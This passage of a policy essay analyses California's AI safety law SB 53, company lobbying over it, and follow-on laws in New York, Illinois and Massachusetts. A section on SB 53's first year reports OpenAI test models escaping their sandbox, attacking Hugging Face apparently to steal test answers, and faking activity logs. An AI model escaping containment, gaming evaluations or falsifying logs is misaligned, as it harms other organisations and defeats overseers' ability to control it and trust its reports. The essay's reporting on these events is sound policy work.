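No one has publicly taken responsibility for the changes. Wiener told the Public Press on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details. The newspaper then asked his staff why the bill had changed and who had made each edit, and a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

The Appropriations Committee, chaired by Buffy Wicks, released SB 53 with amendments on 29 August, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). The analysis of the 2 September text no longer mentions audits and gives the revenue threshold as $500 million, so the committee probably made both changes. Cost to the state is an unlikely reason for dropping the audits, since developers would have hired the auditors themselves. The same analysis put the Justice Department's costs under the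 bill at about $2 million a year, mostly for staff to handle reports and enforce the law.

The amendments of 5 September came out of negotiations with the governor. Wiener told the privacy committee on 11 September that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" before making them, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, also said the final round came out of talks with the administration and other interested parties. Newsom had already vetoed one of Wiener's AI bills, so his staff had more bargaining power than any company. Neither man told the committee which changes the administration had requested.

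Mebust listed more participants, including technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Wiener had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance".

The trade associations' influence is the easiest to trace. In July, CalChamber and its allies sent legislators a long list of objections to the 8 July draft. They opposed giving the Attorney General unchecked power to redefine which companies the law covered. They wanted simpler definitions, as well as exemptions for publicly available information, lawful federal operations and harms to which a model had not materially contributed. They also asked that safety plans be less detailed, that companies be allowed to rely on the model cards they already publish, and that contractors not count as employees. The 5 September text met all of these requests. It went further than the associations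 had asked on contractors, whom they had suggested protecting under a different label.

Legislators rejected some of the trade groups' requests. They refused a 60-day period to correct violations and a more flexible deadline for incident reports, and they kept company size as a test of who was covered. In September, CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA thanked Wiener for his changes but still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The groups' July objections can't show whether they asked for the removal of audits, because the draft they were discussing had none.

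OpenAI may have influenced one addition. It had argued in a letter to Newsom that a company complying with federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state rules. The July text had no such provision, but the final law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules or guidance in place of some state requirements if they are at least as strict.

### What Anthropic's "technical assistance" could mean

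The phrase could cover anything from checking whether a definition made technical sense to drafting whole clauses. Neither Wiener's office nor Anthropic has published the advice, so there is no equivalent of the July 2024 letter to compare with the bill.

Anthropic's one clear influence on the text was the revenue threshold. On 7 July 2025 the company published a proposal for a transparency law with a threshold of $100 million. Nine days later the privacy committee added the same threshold to SB 53 and cited the proposal. This narrowed the bill by exempting smaller companies that had trained very large models. But the threshold later rose to $500 million, well above Anthropic's published figure.

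Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final cuts, and its lobbyist spoke in support at the hearing on 11 September. Anthropic was not on the list of supporters in July, when the bill still included audits. The timing is consistent with Anthropic having waited for a weaker bill, but it is thin evidence, because the Future of Life Institute, whose head had attacked Anthropic over SB 1047, also joined the list only after July.

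The endorsement itself counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted all of the cuts. The company named three areas in which lawmakers should build on SB 53:

- The computing threshold might miss some powerful models.
- Developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards.
- Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

Legislators had just reduced the detail the bill required and taken away the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer. The simpler explanation is that someone other than Anthropic asked for those changes, though Anthropic may have accepted them in private and regretted them in public. Anthropic's request to give regulators flexibility was also a shift from 2024, when it wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold for covered models but not lower it.

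Anthropic did not mention the missing audits, the lower maximum fine or the new limit on reporting stolen weights. It may not have asked for any of these cuts, but it had a good opportunity to call for legislators to reverse them three days after the last one was made, and it did not do so. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September and the Senate a day later, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

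### What became of Amodei's demand for stronger incentives

In his August 2024 letter to Newsom, Amodei named three things a good AI law needed: openness from companies about their safety practices, an incentive for them to make their safety plans effective, and no needless burdens. He wanted the incentive because he worried that transparency alone would let companies get away with weak plans. Anthropic's July letter had proposed creating that incentive through liability after a catastrophe.

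By June 2025 Amodei was asking for less. In a *New York Times* op-ed opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, he called for a national transparency standard requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for serious risks and what they do about them. He still wanted legal incentives, but now to keep companies disclosing as commercial pressure grew.

Anthropic's proposal of 7 July 2025 followed the same approach. Large developers would publish a safety framework, and lying about compliance with it would be illegal. The proposal would not penalize a company that told the truth about a bad framework, which was the case that had worried Amodei in 2024.

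When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, it listed as one of the bill's achievements that companies would be accountable for their published commitments "or face monetary penalties". It did not call for liability or any other consequence for a weak plan, even in its list of areas for improvement. It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That description is harsher than Amodei's assessment of the amended SB 1047, which he thought largely let companies write their own plans.

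Critics who say Anthropic moved towards transparency-only laws are therefore right about its public position in 2025. The company attributed its support for SB 53 to "careful consideration of the lessons learned" from SB 1047, but didn't say what those lessons were. One obvious lesson was that Newsom would veto an ambitious bill. That could explain why Anthropic supported a modest one, but it doesn't explain why the company left liability off its list of future improvements.

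It is much harder to show that this shift weakened SB 53. Wiener published his transparency draft a day after Anthropic's proposal, too soon for the proposal to have shaped it, although he and Anthropic could have talked earlier. Amodei's op-ed came a month before the draft and could have had some effect. But the veto and the governor's working group are enough to explain why Wiener left out liability, and he credited the group's report with shaping the bill.

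SB 53 also closely resembles the law that Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but without the liability provisions. Companies write their own plans, and no new agency judges the contents. The state can punish a company for hiding or ignoring its plan, even if no harm has occurred.

Of Amodei's three requirements, SB 53 best meets the one about avoiding burdens. By Anthropic's account, it requires little new from the leading developers, and the startups that had worried about SB 1047 have few or no duties under it.

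SB 53 mostly meets the transparency requirement. The public can read each large developer's framework and a summary of its risk assessments, and the law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But developers can redact trade secrets and security details, and SB 53, unlike SB 1047, gives no official the right to see the redacted material. Woodside defended SB 53's disclosures as "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators decide what to regulate next. The disclosures can do that only if they are accurate and detailed, and no independent auditor will check them.

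SB 53 only partly meets the requirement for an incentive. A developer that breaks its own published promises now risks a fine, which is an improvement on the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024. But that risk also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework faces nothing worse than public disapproval. Victims of a disaster could still sue under ordinary negligence law, and a published framework might help them show what the company knew. But SB 53 lacks the instruction, included in SB 1047 at Anthropic's request, for courts to consider the quality of the developer's plan.

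## The argument that a modest law beats a vetoed strict one

Defenders of SB 53, the weaker bill, start from the fact that it has been in force since 1 January 2026, while SB 1047 never took effect. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener said he had worked hard with Newsom on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign".

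### Why supporters settled for disclosure

Woodside, whose group sponsored SB 53, defended the bill as more than a substitute for the stricter one that was vetoed. He told the San Francisco Public Press that nobody really knows yet what harms AI will cause. If he is right, a legislature that writes detailed safety standards now may well guard against the wrong things. It would do better to make companies publish their plans and report what goes wrong, then write the next law around the problems that turn up. Woodside called this approach "evidence-generating policy".

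The idea appealed to people who would have disliked a stricter bill. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the libertarian Reason Foundation praised SB 53 for leaving companies room to experiment, and expected the law's reports to help policymakers refine legislation.

In its endorsement, Anthropic warned that without a law, companies building ever more powerful models would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If existing practices would otherwise get worse, a law that only makes them mandatory would be worth passing without waiting for a stronger one.

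Wiener also argued that a light law now could prevent a heavy one later. At a hearing in September 2025, a Republican legislator asked how the state could avoid stifling innovation. Wiener answered that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the strong reaction that followed might squelch innovation. Anthropic made a similar point when it contrasted governing AI "thoughtfully today" with doing so "reactively tomorrow". This argument should reassure industry more than safety advocates, some of whom might welcome a strong reaction. If a modest law makes a strict one less likely after an accident, critics would count that against it.

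Some of SB 1047's opponents came to accept the lighter approach. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised SB 1047, joined the advisory group for *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that called SB 53 "a critical first step". Advising on a report is a weaker sign of support than endorsing a law, and Ball now works for OpenAI. Cuéllar, of Newsom's working group, co-wrote the report.

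OpenAI's change was more striking. It fought both bills, but in August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 tougher, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). By then, its own models had broken out of a test and attacked another company.

### Putting numbers on the argument

The case for the modest bill can be written as a sum. Let *v* be the value of a bill if it becomes law, *p* its chance of doing so, and *d* the change it makes to the chance of a strict law later on. If the later strict law would be worth 10, the score of a bill is

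*v · p + 10 · d*

As an invented example, suppose a strict bill worth 10 has a 20 percent chance of becoming law and a modest bill worth 3 has an 80 percent chance.

| Choice | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bill | 10 × 20% | 2.0 |
| Modest bill with no effect on later laws | 3 × 80% | 2.4 |
| Modest bill that makes a later strict law 10 points less likely | 2.4 − 10 × 10% | 1.4 |
| Modest bill that makes a later strict law 10 points more likely | 2.4 + 10 × 10% | 3.4 |

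The modest bill comes out slightly ahead if it has no effect on later laws, but falls behind if it lowers the chance of a later strict law by more than four percentage points. Nobody can estimate that effect to within four points, so people who agree on everything else in the table can still disagree about which bill to support, depending on whether they expect a first law to lead to a stronger one or take its place.

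Anthropic and its critics may well disagree on other points. A critic who thinks disclosure without audits is worth 1 would give the modest bill 0.8. Anthropic would have scored the July 2024 text of SB 1047 well below 10 because it objected to early enforcement. Anyone who prefers the modest bill's contents would choose it even if both bills were certain to pass.

A company can also change the odds it cites. If Anthropic's full support had raised the strict bill's chance from 20 to 25 percent, that bill would have scored 2.5, slightly more than the modest one. One of the few companies whose support could change the governor's mind has less excuse than a bystander for treating the chance of a veto as fixed.

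Softening one bill requires a different calculation from choosing between two. If amendments cut a bill's value from 10 to 6, they are worthwhile only if they raise its chance of becoming law from 20 percent to more than 33 percent. There is little sign that the 2024 amendments to SB 1047 helped that much, since Newsom vetoed the softened bill for reasons that had almost nothing to do with them. The argument is therefore a much better defense of Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 than of its July 2024 letter, which in any case rested mostly on the claim that its changes would make the law *better*.

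Legislators can also try both bills, one after the other. If they try the strict bill first and turn to the modest one only if it fails, they get the strict law 20 percent of the time and the modest law in 80 percent of the remaining cases, for an expected score of 3.92. Trying the modest bill first and then the strict one, which would replace it, also gives 3.92, because the chances of ending up with each law are the same. The order matters only if the first attempt changes the odds of the second, or if having a weak law or no law between the two attempts does harm.

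Wiener in effect went for the strict bill first.

### What one pair of bills can show

Newsom vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a modest one in 2025, but nobody can say how much of the different outcome came from the milder text, because too much else changed in between. A working group he had appointed issued a report that gave him an expert basis for signing a disclosure law. Anthropic moved from a cautious letter to an endorsement. Congress had considered a ban on state AI laws, which gave California's leaders a new reason to show that the state could act.

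The votes suggest that the legislature was never the main obstacle. According to the Public Press, SB 53 passed the Assembly 57–7 and the Senate 29–8. SB 1047 did somewhat worse in the Assembly but almost as well in the Senate. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, so the "chance of passing" in the table is largely a guess about what he would accept.

His two decisions show that he would sign a transparency-only law with small fines, but not one with a duty of care, a shutdown requirement and yearly audits. They don't show whether he would have signed a bill between the two, which would have tested the argument properly. SB 53 was briefly such a bill, until legislators removed its audits. If his staff privately insisted on removing them, the modest text was needed to get his signature. If a committee or a company was responsible for the cut, California may have given up the audits unnecessarily.

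Newsom signed an AI safety law exactly a year after the veto, which counts against the fear that a strict bill's defeat prevents legislation on the subject for years. The strict bill may even have helped, because the veto led to the working group and SB 53 looked moderate next to its predecessor. A modest bill introduced in 2024, without either advantage, might have had a harder time. That possibility weakens the argument that SB 53's success shows advocates should have asked for less from the start.

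### Cigarette packets and stolen data

Older disclosure laws give some idea of how a modest law affects later laws, though the results differ. California's two bills cannot show this effect.

In 1964, months after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring a blunt health warning on every cigarette packet and in every advertisement. Congress replaced the rule the next year with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act. The act required a much milder warning on packets and barred federal agencies and the states from requiring any warning in advertisements until mid-1969.

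The modest cigarette warning law of 1965 took the place of stronger laws for a long time. Congress later required a firmer label and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971, but it did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes themselves until 2009. The federal labelling law also protected the companies, because the Supreme Court held in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) that it blocked some claims by smokers that manufacturers had failed to warn them.

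California's data breach law worked out differently. Since July 2003 it has required businesses to tell people when someone has probably stolen their personal data. At first the state set no general standard for protecting the data, so a company with poor security could comply by disclosing the theft. In 2004 the legislature added a duty to keep "reasonable security". In 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal information, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records, and public anger soon pushed it to notify people in other states. Other states then copied the law, and by 2018 all fifty had one. That year California also gave consumers the right to sue for fixed sums when poor security led to a breach.

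Two cases picked for their contrast cannot show how often each outcome occurs, but they suggest why the outcomes differed. The cigarette law overrode the agency and the states that might have gone further. The breach law left the legislature free to add to it, and its notices went to the people harmed, who could complain to their representatives.

SB 53 resembles the breach law in the first respect. According to a list of amendments from the California State Assembly, it prevents cities and counties from regulating frontier models, but nothing in it stops the state legislature from passing a stronger law. It is less like the breach law in who receives the information, because companies report incidents to a state office and the public learns of them only in summaries.

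If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode state law, the result would be closer to the cigarette law. Wiener said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He was defending the law against an executive order that discouraged state regulation of AI, so he had reason to stress its virtues. Still, he had wanted a much stronger law in 2024 and was now proposing the modest one for the whole country, which is roughly what critics mean when they say a first law lowers expectations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had already objected to making SB 53 the national standard, citing the working group's own view that transparency is not enough without independent verification.

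### SB 53's first year

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published its plan for complying with California's AI safety law, becoming the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over a model, and explained how the company would respond to an incident.

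The state has struggled to check whether companies keep to the plans they publish. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported. An auditor's report might have shown whether they were, but the audits her committee had wanted would not have begun until 2030.

Companies have also weakened their frameworks on an important point. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain danger thresholds. Anthropic had hoped SB 53 would stop competition from eroding safety programmes. The law can keep companies disclosing their promises, but it lets them weaken or drop those promises as long as they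 publish the change and their reasons.

The number of incidents companies have reported is not yet public. ObjectSecurity, a security company, notes that the state must publish anonymised summaries every year starting in 2027.

The law did not require anyone to report the year's best-known incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected their test environment to outside software. They used the flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that 700 AI agents joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

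Jonathan Snow, an official in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. The law's remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer, but only outside an evaluation. Investigators from the research nonprofit METR found that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That sounds much like the deception legislators had in mind, but the agents did it during an evaluation.

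Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right about the reporting rule. The bill would have required a report if a model acting on its own demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that stealing test answers did not increase the risk of mass casualties. But agents that can break out of a secure environment and into another company's servers are a fair example of what the rule was for.

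Audits under SB 1047 might have covered what the actual investigation left out. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the failure. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to judge compliance with the whole bill, regardless of the company's preferences.

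### What the Attorney General did instead

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws that are not specific to AI, one against unfair business practices and one on public nuisances.

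The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, misled the public about its safeguards, and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of them all.

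This is a poor result for evidence-generating policy. The state learned of those 80 incidents through an investigation, after another company noticed an attack. The law was meant to show legislators where the dangers lie, but it did not cover testing, where these dangers appeared.

The lawsuit also complicates the choice between a strict law and a modest one, because it shows that California already had other powers. Bonta is seeking an injunction and civil penalties without SB 1047. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed the same month by four nonprofits, seeks an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. If courts accept these claims, the old laws could fill part of the gap that SB 53 left. Published frameworks might help, since a company's written promises are useful evidence in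 a case about misleading the public. But a lawsuit over the first large escape could be filed only after the escape had happened, and the courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

### Where the pressure for stronger rules came from

SB 53 is now under more pressure to expand than its critics would have predicted. OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. Its proposal defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but might miss a different kind of escape.

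*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Newsom went further on 18 September, when he ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due on 16 November. The version of SB 1047 that he vetoed had included compulsory audits and a shutdown requirement.

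This looks like a first law leading to a stronger one, and SB 53 probably helped. It gave legislators a text to amend, an office they could ask why it had received no report, and a gap that was easy to identify. Ziosi and colleagues, who support the law, say fuller incident reporting is among the fixes California still needs. But the hack created most of the pressure, and the public heard about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. California might have responded just as strongly if SB 53 had never passed.

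There are also signs of the opposite effect. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the view that the 2024 veto had been a mistake, a spokesperson replied that the question ignored his signing of SB 53. Without that law, Newsom would have found the question harder to answer. The spokesperson also said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", so his office was using the law as a reason to move on from the veto and to expect further changes.

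Even if the order does lead to compulsory audits, they will start later than they would have under SB 1047. Moses points out that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that a faster start generally needs a two-thirds vote or a special route such as the budget. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 1047's first audits were due. A former OpenAI employee similarly told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

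## Whether later state bills aimed lower

If SB 53 lowered expectations, later bills in other states should have required less as a result. We can test this in three states. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, but the state's governor had not yet acted on it. Illinois and Massachusetts took up their main bills in 2026, when SB 53 was in force.

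### How a first law can hold down the next one

The simplest way SB 53 could weaken later state bills is by being copied. A legislator who wants an AI safety law can take SB 53's definitions, which another legislature has already debated and the big developers already work with, but copying them also copies their gaps.

An existing law also helps opponents of a stricter bill, who can argue that California has found the reasonable limit instead of having to argue that AI needs no rules. Anthropic's endorsement of the California law makes that argument more persuasive. A governor who wants to trim a bill can ask for harmony with other states, which sounds better than giving in to lobbyists. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI promotes this kind of harmony as "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws add up to a national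 standard.

The same habits can also lead legislators to demand more. A legislator who copies SB 53 faces little opposition to most of the bill and can concentrate on winning one addition, such as audits. If other states then come under pressure to match the stricter version, harmonisation helps bring about the stronger laws the critics want.

If a bill written after 2024 was weaker, that alone doesn't show that SB 53 was the cause, because the veto of SB 1047 had already made legislators cautious. Encode, which backed New York's RAISE Act, defended the bill by saying it took account of the industry's main complaints about SB 1047. For example, it created no new regulator and placed no requirements on cloud providers.

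Legislators also narrowed the RAISE Act before SB 53 could have affected it. As introduced in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required yearly independent audits and protected whistleblowers. Legislators dropped both provisions before passing the bill in June, a month before Wiener added safety frameworks to SB 53. Some later accounts wrongly place the audits in the passed bill. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists them among the provisions the governor's rewrite removed, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York had "initially passed" them.

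### What New York's legislature passed

Even without audits, the New York bill that passed in June 2025 was much stronger than SB 53. The State Senate's final version covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. Before releasing a model, a developer had to publish a safety plan, put appropriate safeguards in place, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

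The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by crimes a model committed on its own.

Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Theft of model weights, failure of safety controls, or a model acting without a user's request counted as an incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. State officials could read the redacted parts of a safety plan unless federal law forbade it. The Attorney General could seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

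After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York legislators still sought enforcement before harm occurred. Their bill was stricter in one respect than the version he vetoed, because it would have let the state fine a developer for releasing an unreasonably dangerous model without waiting for harm or an imminent threat.

### Jack Clark's objections

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticised the bill on X soon after it passed. Anthropic had not taken an official position, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Clark wrote that the company had given feedback on the bill and that it had improved, but that some concerns remained:

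- Some key definitions were too broad or unclear for a company to know how to comply.
- A company might get no chance to fix a faulty safety plan before the state took action.
- The definition of a safety incident was so wide, and 72 hours so short, that companies would send in trivial reports and lose sight of serious problems.
- The state could apparently impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, which was a real risk to "smaller companies".

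Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, called parts of this misleading. He said the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for their final training runs, and that Clark was repeating a falsehood lobbyists had spread about startups. Courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations, he said. He added that the 72-hour deadline matched the one for cyber incidents in financial services and that the first report could be short. He thought giving companies a chance to fix mistakes before enforcement would leave the law "effectively toothless".

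Bores had the stronger argument about small companies, though the bill did cover some firms that are small by other measures. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* pointed out that it would apply to developers with huge training runs and no revenue, and named Safe Superintelligence as a likely example. A $10 million fine would hurt such a firm more than it would hurt Google. But few readers would take "smaller companies" to mean ones with $100 million to spend on computing power. Anthropic's critics accused Clark of lying.

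Clark's other points were partly right. The bill did lack a right to correct violations and a lower cap for minor ones, although it directed courts to set fines by severity. In discussing incidents, he omitted the requirement that an event show an increased risk of critical harm, which would have excluded most trivial reports.

Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, also wrote publicly that any state proposal should deal narrowly with transparency. This is the most direct evidence for the charge that Anthropic lowered expectations, because both houses of a large state's legislature had just passed a bill that set a safety standard. He wrote this before SB 53 contained any disclosure rules, so Anthropic was arguing for that limit before California had a law to copy.

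### Hochul's rewrite

In New York a governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the following year. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to propose replacing the RAISE Act's text with an almost word-for-word copy of SB 53's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). At first she treated this as her best offer, but legislative leaders won some provisions back, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the original bill on 19 December and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

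The table compares the June text with the amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Amended law | Amended law compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such rule | Same |
| Companies with full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same |
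| Theft of model weights | Report if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Report only if it results in death or injury | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Stricter; SB 53 allows 15 days in ordinary cases |
| Redacted parts of safety plans | State may read nearly all | Company keeps them for five years; no stated right of access | Same |
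| Injunctions | Attorney General may seek one | Not mentioned | Same |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Higher for repeat violations |
| Regulator | No new office | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules | Stronger |
| Whistleblowers | No specific protection | No specific protection | Weaker |

The new office could matter more than the other gains because it can consider adding reporting requirements without a new vote in the legislature. Large developers must also register with it, disclose their main owners and pay its running costs. Bores said the sponsors had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in the industry had claimed it was. His remark also confirms that companies were making this argument within three months of SB 53's signing.

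The incident rules are the clearest example of how copying California's law weakened New York's bill. Copying only 12 lines was enough, the San Francisco Public Press found. The June text would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so it would have been in force when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that July. The first kind of incident it listed was a model acting on its own, without a user's request, though OpenAI could still have disputed that the attack showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law uses the same definition that let the attack go unreported in California.

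### Who wanted New York's changes

Hochul's explanation in her signing memo was that the bill would have imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That resembles Clark's first objection, but many others with far more money behind them were raising the same objection.

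Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with New York lobbying firms and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, asked Hochul to veto the bill. Alphabet and Meta were concentrating their lobbying money on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

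A super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also ran an attack advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. One person who had seen Hochul's changes told Transformer that the super PAC had "scared her", but this is a guess about what Hochul felt. Her office said that donations did not affect her decisions. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that Bores, on the other side, had held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign.

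There is no public sign that Anthropic asked Hochul for the rewrite. The amended law addresses some of Clark's complaints by narrowing the definition of an incident, lowering fines and focusing on disclosure, but it keeps the 72-hour deadline and gives companies no right to correct mistakes. This makes it seem more likely that Hochul took SB 53 as a package than that she worked through Anthropic's list. After she signed the law, Anthropic publicly supported it and urged Congress to follow California and New York.

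New York's requirements therefore became weaker when Hochul copied SB 53. Hochul and the companies lobbying her best explain the change. Anthropic contributed less directly, by endorsing SB 53 and by arguing in June that states should require nothing beyond transparency.

SB 53 may also have protected the RAISE Act from a veto. In October 2025, insiders told Transformer that they thought a veto unlikely, especially since California had acted. In December, President Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws, which gave a governor some reason to stay close to a law already enacted. Without SB 53, Hochul might have signed something stronger or nothing at all.

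### Illinois copied the text and added audits

Illinois legislators also started from SB 53, but they wrote a stronger bill. Their bill, SB 315, closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that legislators modeled the bill on those laws at the urging of industry lobbyists who wanted a "de facto" national standard.

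Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent evaluator, which no other state requires. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million after that. The law also adds duties on internal whistleblower reports and stops cities and counties from regulating AI.

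The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. SB 53 briefly included a similar audit requirement, but it would have started two years later than Illinois's.

Anthropic supported SB 315 and says it was the first AI lab to do so, according to Anintent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*. It also had concerns about the text. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that late amendments responded to Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, one of SB 53's sponsors. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information.

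The public account doesn't specify which requests came from Anthropic and which came from others. Rules on proprietary information could limit what the public learns from an audit, while clear qualifications for auditors could make audits more reliable. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens, but the report does not link either change to Anthropic. The audits survived, unlike the early fines Anthropic had objected to in SB 1047.

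OpenAI also supported the bill. TechNet opposed the audits, arguing that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Capitol News Illinois reported. The House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

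Illinois's requirements became stricter. The Hugging Face attack can't explain this, because legislators had passed the bill in May, before the attack. Support from Anthropic and OpenAI probably helped, since it weakened TechNet's claim to speak for the industry on audits. Anthropic can therefore take some of the credit, but shares it with OpenAI. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 without mentioning that the bill didn't require audits.

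### Massachusetts and the evaluations every four months

The Massachusetts proposal goes further because its evaluators would judge the models themselves. Leading developers would need an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least once every 120 days, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The evaluators would estimate the risk of a disaster that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. They would not have to rely on the developer's own guidelines, and their findings would be public.

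A yearly compliance audit like Illinois's would be an additional requirement. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224*, one of the texts from July 2026, would also require developers to update a risk report at least every 180 days and compare the level of each type of risk with that in their last report.

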